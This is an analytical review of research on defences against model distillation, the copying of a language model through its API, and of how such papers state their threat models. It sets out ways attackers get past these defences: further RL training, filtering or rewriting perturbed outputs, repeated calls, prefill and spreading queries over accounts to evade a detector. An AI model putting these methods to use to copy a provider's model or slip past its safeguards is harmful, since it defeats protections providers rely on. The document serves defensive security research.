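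To support this, the group trained several small models by each method on the same problems. For Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy on three collections of maths problems was 20% after distillation, 24% after RL and 31% after distillation followed by RL. The order was the same for Gemma 2B. The three small Qwen models also did best with both, but only by 0.5 to 1.3 points over RL alone.

Distillation and RL seem to teach different things. Distillation increased the range of problems that the student model could solve at least once in many attempts, while RL made it more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. This may be because distillation penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, so the student spreads its probability widely, including over some wrong answers. RL rewards any correct answer, so the student can concentrate on the few it finds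 easiest. If the student never produces a correct answer, RL has little to reinforce, whereas distillation supplies correct answers to learn from.

Accuracy measured straight after distillation can make a defence look stronger than it is. A student model trained on perturbed responses may answer badly on average but still solve a problem occasionally, and RL can build on those successes.

The group tested this with ADS, using Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student and an RL-trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. They used three strengths of ADS, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%. The table shows the student's average accuracy on the three collections.

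| What the student learned from | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Normal responses | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| ADS, teacher reduced by 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| ADS, teacher reduced by 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| ADS, teacher reduced by 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

RL closed the gaps of about 3 and 7 points that the two weaker settings had caused. At the strongest setting, it reduced the gap from 25 points to about 6. That setting is of little practical interest, because no customer would pay for a teacher that had lost 86% of its accuracy.

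The averages are weaker evidence against ADS than they look. A student trained with RL alone reached 40.3%, so distilling on the undefended teacher's normal responses first added only 0.3 points, which left ADS almost no benefit to remove. The results on Minerva, one of the three collections, are more informative because distillation on normal responses added 2.5 points there over RL alone. Students that learned from the two milder ADS settings kept nearly all of that gain.

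A second test had the opposite result. With Llama-3.2-3B as the student and a larger Qwen model as the teacher, the student's average accuracy after RL was 27.9% if it had first learned from normal responses, 22.3% if it had learned from ADS responses at the 10% setting, and 21.4% at the 30% setting. RL widened the gap at the 10% setting from 1.4 points to 5.6. RL alone gave 24.3%, so an attacker facing ADS would have done better to ignore the teacher, which is what a defence against distillation is supposed to achieve.

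The group acknowledges that ADS "can in some cases be effective", but suggests that the student may simply have had a worse teacher. The word "easily" in the title is still too strong for ADS, because the defence survived in the setting where distillation added most to RL. The group trained the student on the responses as ADS produced them, so it is unknown whether the defence would also survive an attacker who cleaned the responses first.

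*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports stronger results on summarised reasoning, the protection that several providers use. In a test with openly available models, a student trained on material derived from summaries was less accurate after distillation than one trained on full reasoning traces, but the gap on the harder problems essentially disappeared after RL. The researchers found much the same with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, but had no full traces from Gemini Flash 3.6 for comparison. Students that learned from summaries sometimes did worse on GSM8K, and a small gap reappeared after a second round of distillation and RL. The researchers told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results before publishing.

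All the student models that went through both kinds of training had at most 3 billion parameters, and every task was mathematics. Rival laboratories train far larger models and want other skills, such as programming. RL also depends on a program that can check the answers. Someone copying a model's prose or legal advice has no such program, so these results may not apply to those cases.

### Permitted attacks and tested attacks

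The Oxford group says that earlier researchers misspecified the threat model because they assumed no training after distillation. That is a fair description of what they tested. But Libon and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's local work, which permits reweighting and RL, although nobody had tried either attack. A defence paper that stated Q, D and P on those terms would therefore already have claimed robustness to both, even if its authors had thought of neither.

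Readers can learn from a stated threat model which attacks would refute a claim, but not which attacks the researchers ran. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had clear limits on the attacker, but their evaluations did not search thoroughly enough for attacks within those limits.

Libon and colleagues say that researchers must exhaust the attacker's power within the assumed threat model before making any robustness claim, and they cite the reweighting results as an example. No paper could literally meet that condition, because there is always another local step to try. But a paper can list the local steps the researchers tried, which would show readers what remains to be tried. Published tests of ADS have mostly taken the steps separately. An attacker could combine cleaning, extra calls, reweighting and RL, and the combination could have a larger effect than any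 one of them alone.

Whether a defence appears robust can depend on the choice of local step. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) pushes the teacher's internal activity towards one of four styles that are hard to learn from, such as working on an irrelevant problem before returning to the question, or starting with a wrong approach and then correcting it. On GSM8K, this lowered the accuracy of three of the four student models by about 9 to 11%. Ngo and Chattopadhyay then tried two ways of cleaning the responses. A program that rewords and reorders paragraphs did not help the students recover, but when Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrote the responses in a plain, consistent style, the students could easily learn from them again. Both attacks have the same Q, D and P, so a paper could have reported the defence as robust or broken depending on which attack it ran. Ngo and Chattopadhyay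 reported both and listed the failure among their limitations.

The result may not carry over to the strongest commercial models. The rewriting model has 14 billion parameters and the teacher, Gemma 3, has 12 billion, so the attacker already had a model about as large as the one they were copying. Some of the students' recovery might have come from the rewriter's own reasoning, although it was instructed not to recompute anything. An attacker copying a frontier model would have no rewriter of equal strength. The threat model leaves out this difference because it does not count local computing.

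The same rule is hard to apply to RL. The Oxford group calls RL the most computationally demanding part of training a language model after its initial training on text. An attacker who copies a model because they can't afford RL won't use it, but a laboratory building a competitor probably will. The adaptation budget of Allouah and colleagues is one attempt to limit local work, but it covers only reweighting, and their experiments fixed the selectivity η instead of a value of ρ.

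Authors can avoid the problem by fixing the attacker's training method in the threat model. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* does this by specifying an attacker who sees full reasoning traces as text, has no access to the model's internals, and trains a smaller student by "standard next-token prediction". Successful RL after distillation would not contradict a claim about that attacker, just as an attack under a different norm does not contradict a claim about small changes to an image. However, this makes the claim much narrower. No provider can make an attacker train in the standard way, so the condition describes an experiment better than a deployment.

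### What else a robustness claim may need to state

A robustness claim should state which model the student started from. ADS lost its effect after RL when the student was a Qwen model, but not when it was a Llama model. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that Qwen3-8B, a strong student, lost 6 to 7% of its accuracy on tasks where most weaker students lost more.

The student's accuracy before distillation also needs a definition. Savani and colleagues' figures imply that Llama-3.2-3B solved about 35% of GSM8K problems at that stage. Allouah and colleagues report 0.8% for the same model, and the Oxford group gives 0.8% in one comparison and 21.1% in another. Differences in prompts and in how the researchers extracted answers probably explain much of this variation. The claim that a defence leaves the student "worse than before distillation" could therefore be true with a baseline of 35% and false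 with one of 0.8%, even if the student's final accuracy were the same.

A claim should also say what training follows distillation and what accuracy the student would reach with that training alone. Without the RL-only figure of 40.3%, ADS would appear to have failed completely in the Qwen results, and without the figure of 24.3%, readers could not tell that the defended responses had left the Llama student worse off.

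Q, D and P do not cover what the attacker knows about the defence, and the newer attacks differ in how much knowledge they assume. Further training requires no knowledge of ADS. Ngo and Chattopadhyay gave their rewriting model general instructions because they assumed the attacker did not know which styles the teacher used. An attacker who knew the four styles could write more specific instructions and might recover more. The defence uses a secret key to pick a style for each request, and the provider can replace the key if it leaks. The set of styles is harder to keep secret, because anyone who collects enough responses can see the styles in them.

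That defence also depends on a separate detector, because it alters responses only for users the detector has flagged as malicious. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assumed this detector existed rather than building one. When they altered half of the training responses or fewer, the students did about as well as with no defence, and the damage was pronounced only when they altered three-quarters or more. An attacker who spread the work over many accounts and kept half of them unflagged would therefore defeat the defence without cleaning any responses. A claim about a selective defence needs to state what share of the attacker's responses the defence alters.

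Finally, the claim needs a measure of success for customers as well as attackers. Allouah and colleagues examined a defence by Ma and colleagues that rewrites reasoning traces after the teacher has produced them. The defence does very well by the usual measures, raising the teacher's reported accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 91.6% and lowering the student's from 57.7% to 8.6%. But in the training data that Ma and colleagues released, the median trace length fell from 240 words to 2, so the student had almost no reasoning to learn from and a customer would have had almost none to read.

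## What do published distillation defences say about the attacker?

Libon and colleagues argue that researchers have tested distillation defences against one minimal attacker. This attacker sends each plain prompt once, receives only text, and trains the student on that text without filtering or editing it. The size of the benchmark sets the number of prompts. According to Libon and colleagues, six works use this attacker and differ only in their benchmarks, teachers and students: ADS, DOGe, PART, the trace-rewriting defence of Ma and colleagues, TraceGuard, and a benchmark study called DistillGuard. A seventh, by Fang and colleagues, also gives the attacker logprobs.

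Four papers can be checked directly for what they say about the attacker, two from before the June 2026 proposal and two from after it. They are a selection, so they can't show how common any practice is.

The two earlier defences change the teacher's reasoning but not its final answers. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains the teacher's last layer so that its reasoning differs more from what small proxy students would write. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces PART, which rewrites each trace after the teacher has produced it. PART removes self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait" and moves conclusions ahead of the steps that support them.

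*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) describes a later defence called CALA, a small trained component that adjusts the teacher's token scores. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's style steering (November 2026) pushes the teacher towards four styles that are hard to learn from.

| | DOGe | PART | CALA | Style steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-model passage | None, but a formal problem statement | None, but a formal problem statement | A paragraph | A section |
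| What the attacker receives | Text | Text, with the trace | Text, with the trace | Text |
| Distinct prompts (D) | Not stated | About 17,000 or 114,000, and smaller samples | Implied by the benchmark | 7,473 on GSM8K |
| Calls (Q) | Implied, one per prompt | Implied, one per prompt | Implied, one per prompt | Implied, one per prompt |
| Attacker's knowledge of the defence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Does not know the styles |
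| Test of an attacker who adapts | None | None | Discarding odd responses | Two kinds of rewriting |
| Student size, in billions of parameters | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 32 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 8 |

### DOGe

Li and colleagues have no section on the threat model, but they do say that the attacker sees only the teacher's outputs. They also write the contest between provider and attacker as an optimisation problem. The provider chooses the last layer's parameters, θ, to achieve

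max over θ of [ P_T(θ) − λ · P_S(θ_S*) ]

P_T is the teacher's performance, P_S is the student's, and λ sets how much weight the provider gives to harming the student. θ_S* are the student's parameters after it has learned to imitate the teacher's outputs as closely as possible.

Li and colleagues call the resulting student "optimally distilled", but their attacker can optimise only the student's parameters. It can't delete a passage, reject a response or query the teacher again for the same prompt. They write the teacher's response to a prompt x as T(x), which allows only one output per prompt. Allouah and colleagues also describe distillation as a game, but their attacker can choose how much to learn from each response.

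Libon and colleagues' description therefore fits DOGe well, except for the word "implicit". Li and colleagues explicitly state the output channel and the training method, but leave out the number of prompts, the input channels and what the attacker knows.

The DOGe paper's claims extend beyond the attacker it defines. Its stated goal is to harm a student of "any" architecture, but its largest students have about 1 billion parameters. It also claims that DOGe protects a model whose weights have been released. An attacker with the weights could run the teacher directly or retrain the one layer that DOGe changed, and the paper tests neither attack.

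The measured harm to the student is also hard to interpret, because the baseline is defined in two ways. In the worst case, a student kept only about a fifth of the accuracy of the "original" student. The description of the metrics defines the original student as one distilled from an undefended teacher, but the caption to the main results defines it as a model with no distillation. Under the first definition, the drop means that the defence removed some of the benefit of copying, while under the second it means that the student did worse than it would have without copying.

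Others have found DOGe less effective. The CALA paper tested DOGe's official code with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. Some runs made the teacher unusable, cutting its accuracy to about 31%. In usable runs, the teacher scored 83 to 87% on GSM8K and the student 55 to 57%, compared with an average of 57.5% for a student of an undefended teacher. Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that a student trained on DOGe responses reached 91% even at the strongest setting that left the teacher usable. The responses broke down towards the end, but the student could learn from the intact opening.

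Both groups were promoting rival defences and used larger students than Li and colleagues did, so their results don't show that the original measurements were wrong. But Li and colleagues did not say how many responses their attacker collected, so readers can't tell from their paper how much of the disagreement comes from the amount of data.

### PART

Ding and colleagues also formally define the problem as finding a rewriting that makes the student perform as badly as possible while keeping the new trace similar to the old one. The attacker trains on one rewritten trace and one answer for each question, without editing them first.

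Libon and colleagues simplify a little here, because Ding and colleagues varied the amount of data as well as the models and benchmarks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on two collections of traces and averaged its accuracy over tests of mathematics, programming and science.

| Number of traces | Student trained on original traces | Student trained on PART traces |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,000 | 49.9% | 42.3% |
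| About 114,000 | 56.1% | 43.6% |

The larger collection added about 6 points with original traces but little more than 1 with PART traces, and the student trained on those PART traces still did worse than one trained on 17,000 originals. The two collections contain different problems, and a different model rewrote the traces in each, so this isn't a clean comparison. Ding and colleagues therefore drew samples of several sizes from the larger collection and found the same pattern. They concluded that making up for PART with more data would be costly for an attacker.

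That is useful evidence about the data budget, and the other three papers provide no comparable evidence. However, Q and D rise together in these tests, and even the largest test is small by commercial standards, since Anthropic attributed about 140 times as many exchanges to its rivals.

Extra calls may matter less for PART than for ADS. PART does not change final answers, so honest users need no more attempts than they would with an undefended teacher, and the matched-utility budget stays the same. Asking again would give the attacker another trace with the same kind of alteration.

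Local editing is the more obvious threat. PART is meant to preserve the information in the trace, and by one measure of wording, 91% of the original fragments still had a close match after rewriting. An attacker who read the paper could take traces from an open model, apply the published rewriting instructions, and train a small model to reverse the change. Ding and colleagues did the rewriting with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so reversing it might not need a large model either. They did not test this attack. It might fail, because a model that restores the order of the steps may not restore whatever made the original useful for training.

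An attacker could also detect PART. Self-talk words made up 2.9% of the original traces and 0.4% of the rewritten ones, and a classifier that only counted these words caught 88.3% of cases with a 1% false alarm rate. Ding and colleagues present this as a benefit to the provider, who could use it like a watermark to recognise copied models. But an attacker could use the same count to learn that the traces had been altered and needed repair. Whether being detectable helps or weakens PART depends on what the attacker is assumed to know, which the paper does not specify.

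Of the four, PART has the best evidence on large students. A 32-billion-parameter student fell from 54.2% to 46.9% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. Its average over all the tests fell by 6.1 points to 63.7%. An attacker would probably accept that score if training on altered traces were the cheapest way to reach it.

### The other works on the list

Libon and colleagues also describe the attackers in the remaining works. These descriptions explain the claim but can't confirm it, because they come from the same paper.

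The defence by Fang and colleagues applies a learned transformation to the teacher's token scores so that they carry less information about how the output depends on the input. The attacker in the test receives logprobs, which is more access than most real attackers have, but the test otherwise follows the usual pattern.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) presents TraceGuard, a defence that rewrites reasoning traces, and tests whether someone could recognise that a trace had been altered. This matters because an attacker who notices the defence is more likely to clean the responses. However, the test doesn't measure how much the attacker could then recover.

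DistillGuard compares several defences under one procedure. It acknowledges that stronger attackers might weaken these defences, but does not define what a stronger attacker could do. The results are comparable because every defence faces the same attacker. If that attacker does not clean the model's outputs, the ranking might not hold for one who does.

Published accounts conflict over how Ma and colleagues tested their trace-rewriting defence. Libon and colleagues list them among those who tested only against an attacker who trains on unprocessed text. Ngo and Chattopadhyay cite the same paper as an example of testing against Parrot, a program that paraphrases text sentence by sentence. If Ngo and Chattopadhyay are right, Libon and colleagues' list contains at least one test against an attacker who edited the text, though a weak one.

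The claim therefore holds for DOGe and, apart from the variation in data, for PART. Libon and colleagues overstate it in their introduction when they say that existing work evaluates "only" against the simple attacker. This conflicts with their own account of Fang and colleagues, and possibly with what Ma and colleagues did.

### CALA and a modest adaptive attack

Neither of the two later papers cites Libon and colleagues or describes the attacker with a (Q, D, P) tuple, but both describe the attacker in words and test against one who adapts. Two papers are too few to show a trend, and without a citation there is no reason to credit the proposal for this.

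The CALA paper limits its threat model to standard training, but it also tests an attacker who filters the responses before training. The attacker scores every response with the student's base model and discards the 20% with the highest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. This filtering requires no knowledge of CALA and no extra calls.

The table compares CALA with ADS at settings that give the teacher about the same accuracy on GSM8K. Each arrow goes from the student's accuracy without filtering to its accuracy with filtering.

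| Teacher accuracy | Student under CALA | Student under ADS |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 55.5% → 56.4% | 61.0% → 59.6% |
| About 84% | 50.8% → 54.0% | 55.7% → 56.7% |
| About 79% | 47.3% → 51.8% | 50.4% → 50.0% |
| About 65% | 34.2% → 44.6% | 38.6% → 41.3% |

CALA protects the teacher better at every setting if the copier doesn't filter the responses, but ADS does better at the two stronger settings if the copier does. The student scored 43.5% with no distillation. At the strongest setting, training on all the responses lowered that score, while discarding a fifth of them and training on the rest raised it slightly.

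The reversal is weak evidence that ADS is better against this attacker, because each figure comes from a single run. When CALA's developers repeated the unfiltered test three times, the student's accuracy under the strongest CALA setting had a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The effect of filtering on CALA is more convincing, because filtering helped the attacker at all four settings and helped more as the defence grew stronger.

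The choice of student can also reverse the ranking. Against a small Gemma student, CALA did better than ADS at every setting. Against Qwen2.5-3B, the two were close at the milder settings, but ADS did better at the strongest one, where the student scored 54.3% under ADS and 67.7% under CALA. The training proxy was also a Qwen model, so using a proxy similar to the attacker's student did not guarantee better protection. The developers report all of this, limit their claim to the settings they tested, and list paraphrasing and attacks that check the answers as untested.

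That list does not include prefill. CALA's training concentrates on positions where the proxy student is unsure of the next token, so prefill might weaken CALA as it weakened ADS, although the proxy's uncertainty is not the same as the teacher's.

### What the November claim covers

Of the four papers, Ngo and Chattopadhyay's describes the attacker most fully. The attacker submits prompts through a public API and sees the output text, but not the weights, token scores or internal activity. The defence acts only on users a detector has flagged, and the detector's design and accuracy "fall outside the scope of this work".

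The paper is open about studying only one part of the system, which is reasonable. But the defence had little effect unless it altered well over half of the responses, so the paper's claim depends on a detector that catches most of an attacker's traffic, and it offers no evidence that such a detector exists.

Their argument for altering responses makes the condition harder to meet. They prefer altering responses to banning accounts because a ban alerts the attacker, who can easily switch to new accounts. Switching also leaves behind the history that a detector needs. If new accounts are as easy to get as they suggest, the attacker will often look like a new customer.

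The detector can also flag honest users by mistake, and they would then get altered answers with no explanation. In one example, the answer to a sum about how many nappies a father changes each day referred to the "diurnal exchange of substrate". Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave the effect of such mistakes to future work, so their finding that honest users lose nothing depends on the detector never flagging one.

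They do test one input channel that the other papers ignore, the system prompt. An attacker who can write it might tell the teacher to use plain English. This instruction defeated a version of the defence that asked for jargon in the prompt, but not the steered version, which changes the model's internal activity directly. The evidence illustrates one style and doesn't measure a success rate, but the test is relevant because many APIs let users write the system prompt. In Libon and colleagues' terms, it covers two interface profiles, one with an attacker-controlled system prompt and one without.

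In the two rewriting tests, the defence withstood light paraphrasing with an older program, DIPPER, but rewriting by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct removed the protection. After Qwen's rewriting, the students learned more from the three wordier styles, including the false starts and digressions, than from the terse one. Ngo and Chattopadhyay suggest that the longer responses gave the rewriter more detail to keep. An attacker who can rewrite the responses may therefore benefit most from the styles meant to do the most damage.

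The paper describes the defence as a deterrent that raises the attacker's costs. The added cost looks small on GSM8K, where the paper's 12-billion-parameter teacher produced all 7,473 responses in just over two hours on one graphics processor. A 14-billion-parameter rewriter producing text of similar length should need roughly the same time, so the attacker would pay for a few more hours of computing. The cost would be higher for long traces from a frontier model.

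Repeated calls are another gap. The defence picks a style independently for each request, so an attacker who asks the same question twice can choose between two responses. The most damaging style on GSM8K was the digression into an unrelated topic, which alone cut one student's accuracy by up to 32%. If all four styles are equally likely, an attacker who makes two calls per question gets at least one response without that digression for about 94% of questions. Ngo and Chattopadhyay made one call per question, so they could not measure whether choosing between responses would help.

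Their comparison with rival defences uses a slightly more capable attacker than their main claim requires. Before training students, they removed responses that looped endlessly or had no final answer, which they say favours the attacker. With this filter, style steering protected the teacher about as well as ADS and DOGe did. Under ADS, 19.5% of responses lacked a final answer, compared with 1.0% under style steering, so the filter removed much more of the ADS training data.

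The November results therefore support a claim about an attacker whom the detector flags on about three-quarters of requests or more, who asks each question once, and who trains a fairly small student on unmodified or lightly paraphrased responses. Such attackers may exist, and a cheap defence against them could be worth having. The claim does not extend to an attacker who first runs the responses through a capable open model.

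## Should stating the threat model be a minimum reporting standard?

Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe their attacker fully enough for readers to work out where their claim stops applying, but readers of the DOGe paper have to guess how many responses the attacker collected. Libon and colleagues want every paper on an output perturbation defence to describe its attacker. Some of their reasons hold by logic alone, while others depend on how much the results change with the attacker, or on how people who deploy a defence react to a published claim.

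### Meaning, comparison and refutation

Libon and colleagues argue that whether a defence works is "undefined" until someone specifies the attacker. The bird classifier's defence, for example, worked against one attacker and did nothing against another. The argument needs no data, but it proves a little less than they suggest. Every measured result involves some attacker, because somebody trained a student in a particular way, and a patient reader can often reconstruct the conditions, as Libon and colleagues did for ADS. The general claim in the abstract or conclusion, such as the statement that ADS is "effective in blocking such attacks", is the one that lacks a definite meaning. The argument therefore supports asking authors to include the conditions they already know when they make such a claim.

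They also argue that nobody can meaningfully compare two defences described without threat models, because the measurements may involve different attackers. That is true in principle, but the argument is weaker in practice given their own survey, where they report that six works assume the same minimal attacker. If so, those papers are hard to compare because they use different benchmarks, teachers and students, which the three-part threat model doesn't standardise. Two papers that fully describe different attackers could also be impossible to compare, though readers would see why.

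The comparison argument has better support in the experiments. Reweighting and filtering each reversed a ranking that involved ADS, so a ranking against one attacker may not hold against another. To compare defences properly, researchers need to test them against the same set of attackers. A written threat model helps them do that, but they still need to run the tests.

The argument about fair refutation is the most convincing, and the ADS case study includes an example of it that Libon and colleagues don't discuss. They say that an attacker who deletes repeated passages stays within "ADS's own threat model", so the original paper overestimated the defence on its own terms. But Savani and colleagues never said whether their attacker could clean the text, and the rule that local work is unrestricted comes from Libon and colleagues. Savani and colleagues could answer that their claim covered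 only students trained on raw responses, and Libon and colleagues that any real attacker would delete obvious nonsense. Both positions are reasonable, and no experiment can decide between them, because they disagree about what the original claim was. The original paper could have prevented this disagreement with one sentence saying whether the attacker could clean the text.

### What a provider needs to know

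A provider considering a defence knows its own interface but may not know which one the paper assumed. Libon and colleagues give the example of a provider who puts ADS behind an API that allows prefill and wrongly believes the model is protected. The reasoning is sound, but the direct evidence comes from only one defence and one interface feature.

A large provider can test a defence on its own API before relying on it, so a stated threat model mostly saves the provider work. Outside auditors, whom Libon and colleagues also mention, need the statement more because they may have no way to run the test themselves.

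The three-part threat model can't tell a provider whether the defence is worth what it costs honest customers. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, offer a simple model of this decision for classifiers. Let A be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, p the share of queries that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a company gives up by making the classifier robust. Every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, while the robust one handles attacks as accurately as other queries. If all mistakes cost the same, robustness is worthwhile only when

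z < A · p

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of queries, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The limit rises if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs 100 times as much, the same equation gives a limit of about 48 points.

These numbers don't transfer to distillation, where the harm comes from many responses together rather than from individual queries. But a provider still has to estimate how much of its traffic comes from copiers and how much harm the copying does. A defence paper can't supply either figure, but it can report the loss to customers. A provider that applied ADS to everyone at its strongest useful setting would give up 20 points of accuracy.

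### Is an overstated defence worse than none?

Libon and colleagues' boldest claim is that, for a provider, deploying ADS with prefill is "worse than having no defense at all", because false confidence may displace the search for real security. They also suggest that an overstated defence could crowd out better ones.

This prediction about behaviour is true only if the provider believes the claim and then neglects some other protection, and the resulting loss exceeds what the defence gains. As an invented example, suppose a defence makes each response 10% less useful to a copier. If the provider then relaxes its account checks and copiers collect 20% more responses, the total value of what they take changes by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the provider is worse off. If they collect only 5% more, the factor is 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so the weak defence has still helped. Libon and colleagues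 have no data on how providers respond to such claims, so their statement is a conjecture.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, raise a similar concern about certified defences. A certificate guarantees that changing an input by less than a given distance will not alter the classifier's answer. This is about as precise as a robustness claim can be, but they argue that it can still mislead people who don't understand its scope.

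One problem is that readers can misjudge a guarantee if the paper doesn't state the norm. Suppose a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs has a certificate for an ℓ2 distance of 1. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. An attacker who changes every number by δ moves the photograph an ℓ2 distance of δ√3,072, or about 55δ. The guarantee covers such a change only up to a δ of about 0.018, which is less than 5 brightness levels out of 256. The common test allows changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, which exceeds this limit. Someone who read only "certified up to a distance of 1" might assume much wider protection, since 1 is also the full range from black to white.

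A certificate also doesn't show that the classifier's answer is right. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence for every input. It would receive a certificate for every photograph but be useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too, which then guarantees that the wrong answer is stable.

They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They accept that it improves security, but think presenting certificates as guarantees is likely to make users complacent. Like Libon and colleagues, they argue this without measuring it. But they point to research on differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise, to show how someone could measure it. Researchers have studied how people's expectations of privacy affect their habits, and how explanations of differential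 privacy affect their confidence. Similar studies could ask security staff to choose protections after reading a defence paper with or without a threat model.

The position paper supports a reporting standard only in part. Certificates already come with a norm and a distance, so if users misunderstand them, a precise statement isn't enough to prevent false assurance. The statement also has to use terms that users can relate to their own systems. The terms in the proposal for distillation are easier to relate to, because providers know how many calls an account makes and whether their API allows prefill, whereas few people have an intuition for ℓ2 distances.

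In February 2026 Anthropic listed output defences alongside traffic classifiers, information sharing with other laboratories and stricter account verification. Its publications don't suggest that work on output defences is displacing other protections, but nobody knows what it would have done if it had not been developing output defences.

### Choosing an easy attacker

An author could meet the standard by choosing an attacker the defence is certain to beat. The CALA paper came close to this by limiting its threat model to an attacker who trains in the standard way.

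Raff and colleagues found similar problems in attack research. They reviewed eight cases, mostly from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and asked whether anyone would carry them out in practice. One attack on a voice-recognition system appeared to need a room of known size and contents and a fixed distance between the speaker and the microphone. Another defeated face recognition with a printed pattern on a hat, but the pattern would make the wearer more conspicuous to anyone watching. They concluded that the field needs benchmark threat models closer to real use, though they still see scientific value in laboratory ones.

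Libon and colleagues answer that a written threat model makes the assumed attacker "explicit and contestable". Raff and colleagues could criticise the voice attack because they could find out what conditions it needed. This helps readers with enough expertise to object, but not someone who reads only an abstract claiming that a defence will stop distillation. The main conditions therefore need to appear next to the claim, not only in a later technical section.

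A related complaint is that a threat model means little without a strong test. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke justify this complaint, but they also show that other researchers can supply the missing test when a limit is stated.

### How much is known about real attackers?

Authors may object that they can't describe a realistic attacker because nobody knows what real attackers can do. Raff and colleagues are an example of how easily judgements about attackers can go wrong. They called model theft "problematically unrealistic", reasoning that a thief would spend time and money on a copy that was at best as good as the original and would always be behind. One experiment they discussed copied a translation system for a single pair of languages. By their count, copying a commercial service with more than 100 languages would take over 5,000 such attacks, and the thief might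 as well build a translation system instead.

Their ratings were for an average company, and they recommended stronger measures for organisations that offer attackers a high reward. But the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 still don't fit their reasoning. The table gives Anthropic's account of the three laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it tried to obtain |
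|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and uncensored questions rewritten to suit censors |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, programming, data analysis, vision, and later reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the coordination of tools |

Being slightly behind may matter less than Raff and colleagues assumed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copier that reacts this quickly can stay close to the leader.

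Reports like this make it easier to choose a query budget. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, so the known campaigns range from about 100,000 queries to 13 million. The data budget is harder to estimate. Anthropic reports seeing variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, and it isn't obvious how many should count as distinct prompts.

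These figures come from companies with an interest in the subject and describe only the campaigns the companies noticed. A more careful attacker might use fewer calls or spread them more widely. Authors can deal with this uncertainty by reporting results for several budgets, as Libon and colleagues recommend. They don't need to know the real attacker to state which attacker they tested.

### Would a fixed template leave things out?

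Industry reports reveal gaps in Libon and colleagues' three-part description beyond those that reweighting and reinforcement learning exposed. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for developers of advanced AI, explains that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and on the computing power available for training. The three-part description includes the number of outputs but sets no limit on computing power.

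One of DeepSeek's reported methods doesn't fit the template well. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model by asking it to grade answers against a set of criteria. A reward model scores the student's own answers during reinforcement learning, so the attacker needs only the score. A defence such as PART, which doesn't change final answers, would return the same score and so wouldn't hinder this attacker.

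The data budget is also uninformative in this case. Each request contains a new answer written by the student, so almost every call uses a different prompt, and D is nearly equal to Q. Anthropic reports that distillers also ask Claude to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A data budget assumes that prompts are scarce, but here the teacher supplies them.

The interface profile is easier to extend because it is a written description that can include new features as providers add them. Libon and colleagues also explain how to adapt the framework to watermarks, by requiring the attacker to avoid detection as well as train a good student. But their template has no place to state the attacker's goal, which is needed in cases like the grading example.

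A standard would probably last longer if it asked authors to answer questions about the attacker instead of reporting a fixed set of variables. The broad categories in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues still apply to distillation, whereas Anthropic withdrew prefill only months after recommending it. Authors could state what the attacker wants, knows and receives, and what resources the attacker has, using Q, D and P for the parts of the answer they fit.

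The field may need another standard because the general guidance evidently didn't prompt everyone to describe the attacker. The DOGe and PART papers appeared six years later without a section on the threat model. The guidance also uses examples from image classification, such as the size of a change to a picture, so an author could follow it carefully and never think about repeated calls or prefill. Libon and colleagues' main contribution is to restate the general advice in terms of the details that matter for distillation, though their version is no easier to enforce.

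### How much can one case study support?

Libon and colleagues conclude from their test of ADS that such variability is "what happens to any output perturbation defense" when the attacker is unspecified. A single case can't establish this, and the results for PART, where extra data barely helped the student, are evidence against it. The older experiments on classifiers support it better, because several defences there failed when the attacker used only labels.

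A reporting rule needs more evidence behind it if it makes more work for authors. The argument about refutation could be enough on its own to justify requiring a paragraph about the attacker. Libon and colleagues also want defence papers to report results for several attackers, which takes much more work. Whether that should be compulsory depends on how often the extra tests change the conclusion, and nobody has measured this across a representative set of defences.

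### What providers and governments claim

Libon and colleagues worry that providers, lawyers and policymakers will rely on output perturbation as meaningful protection. The public statements of 2026 describe attackers in much more detail than the effect of the defences.

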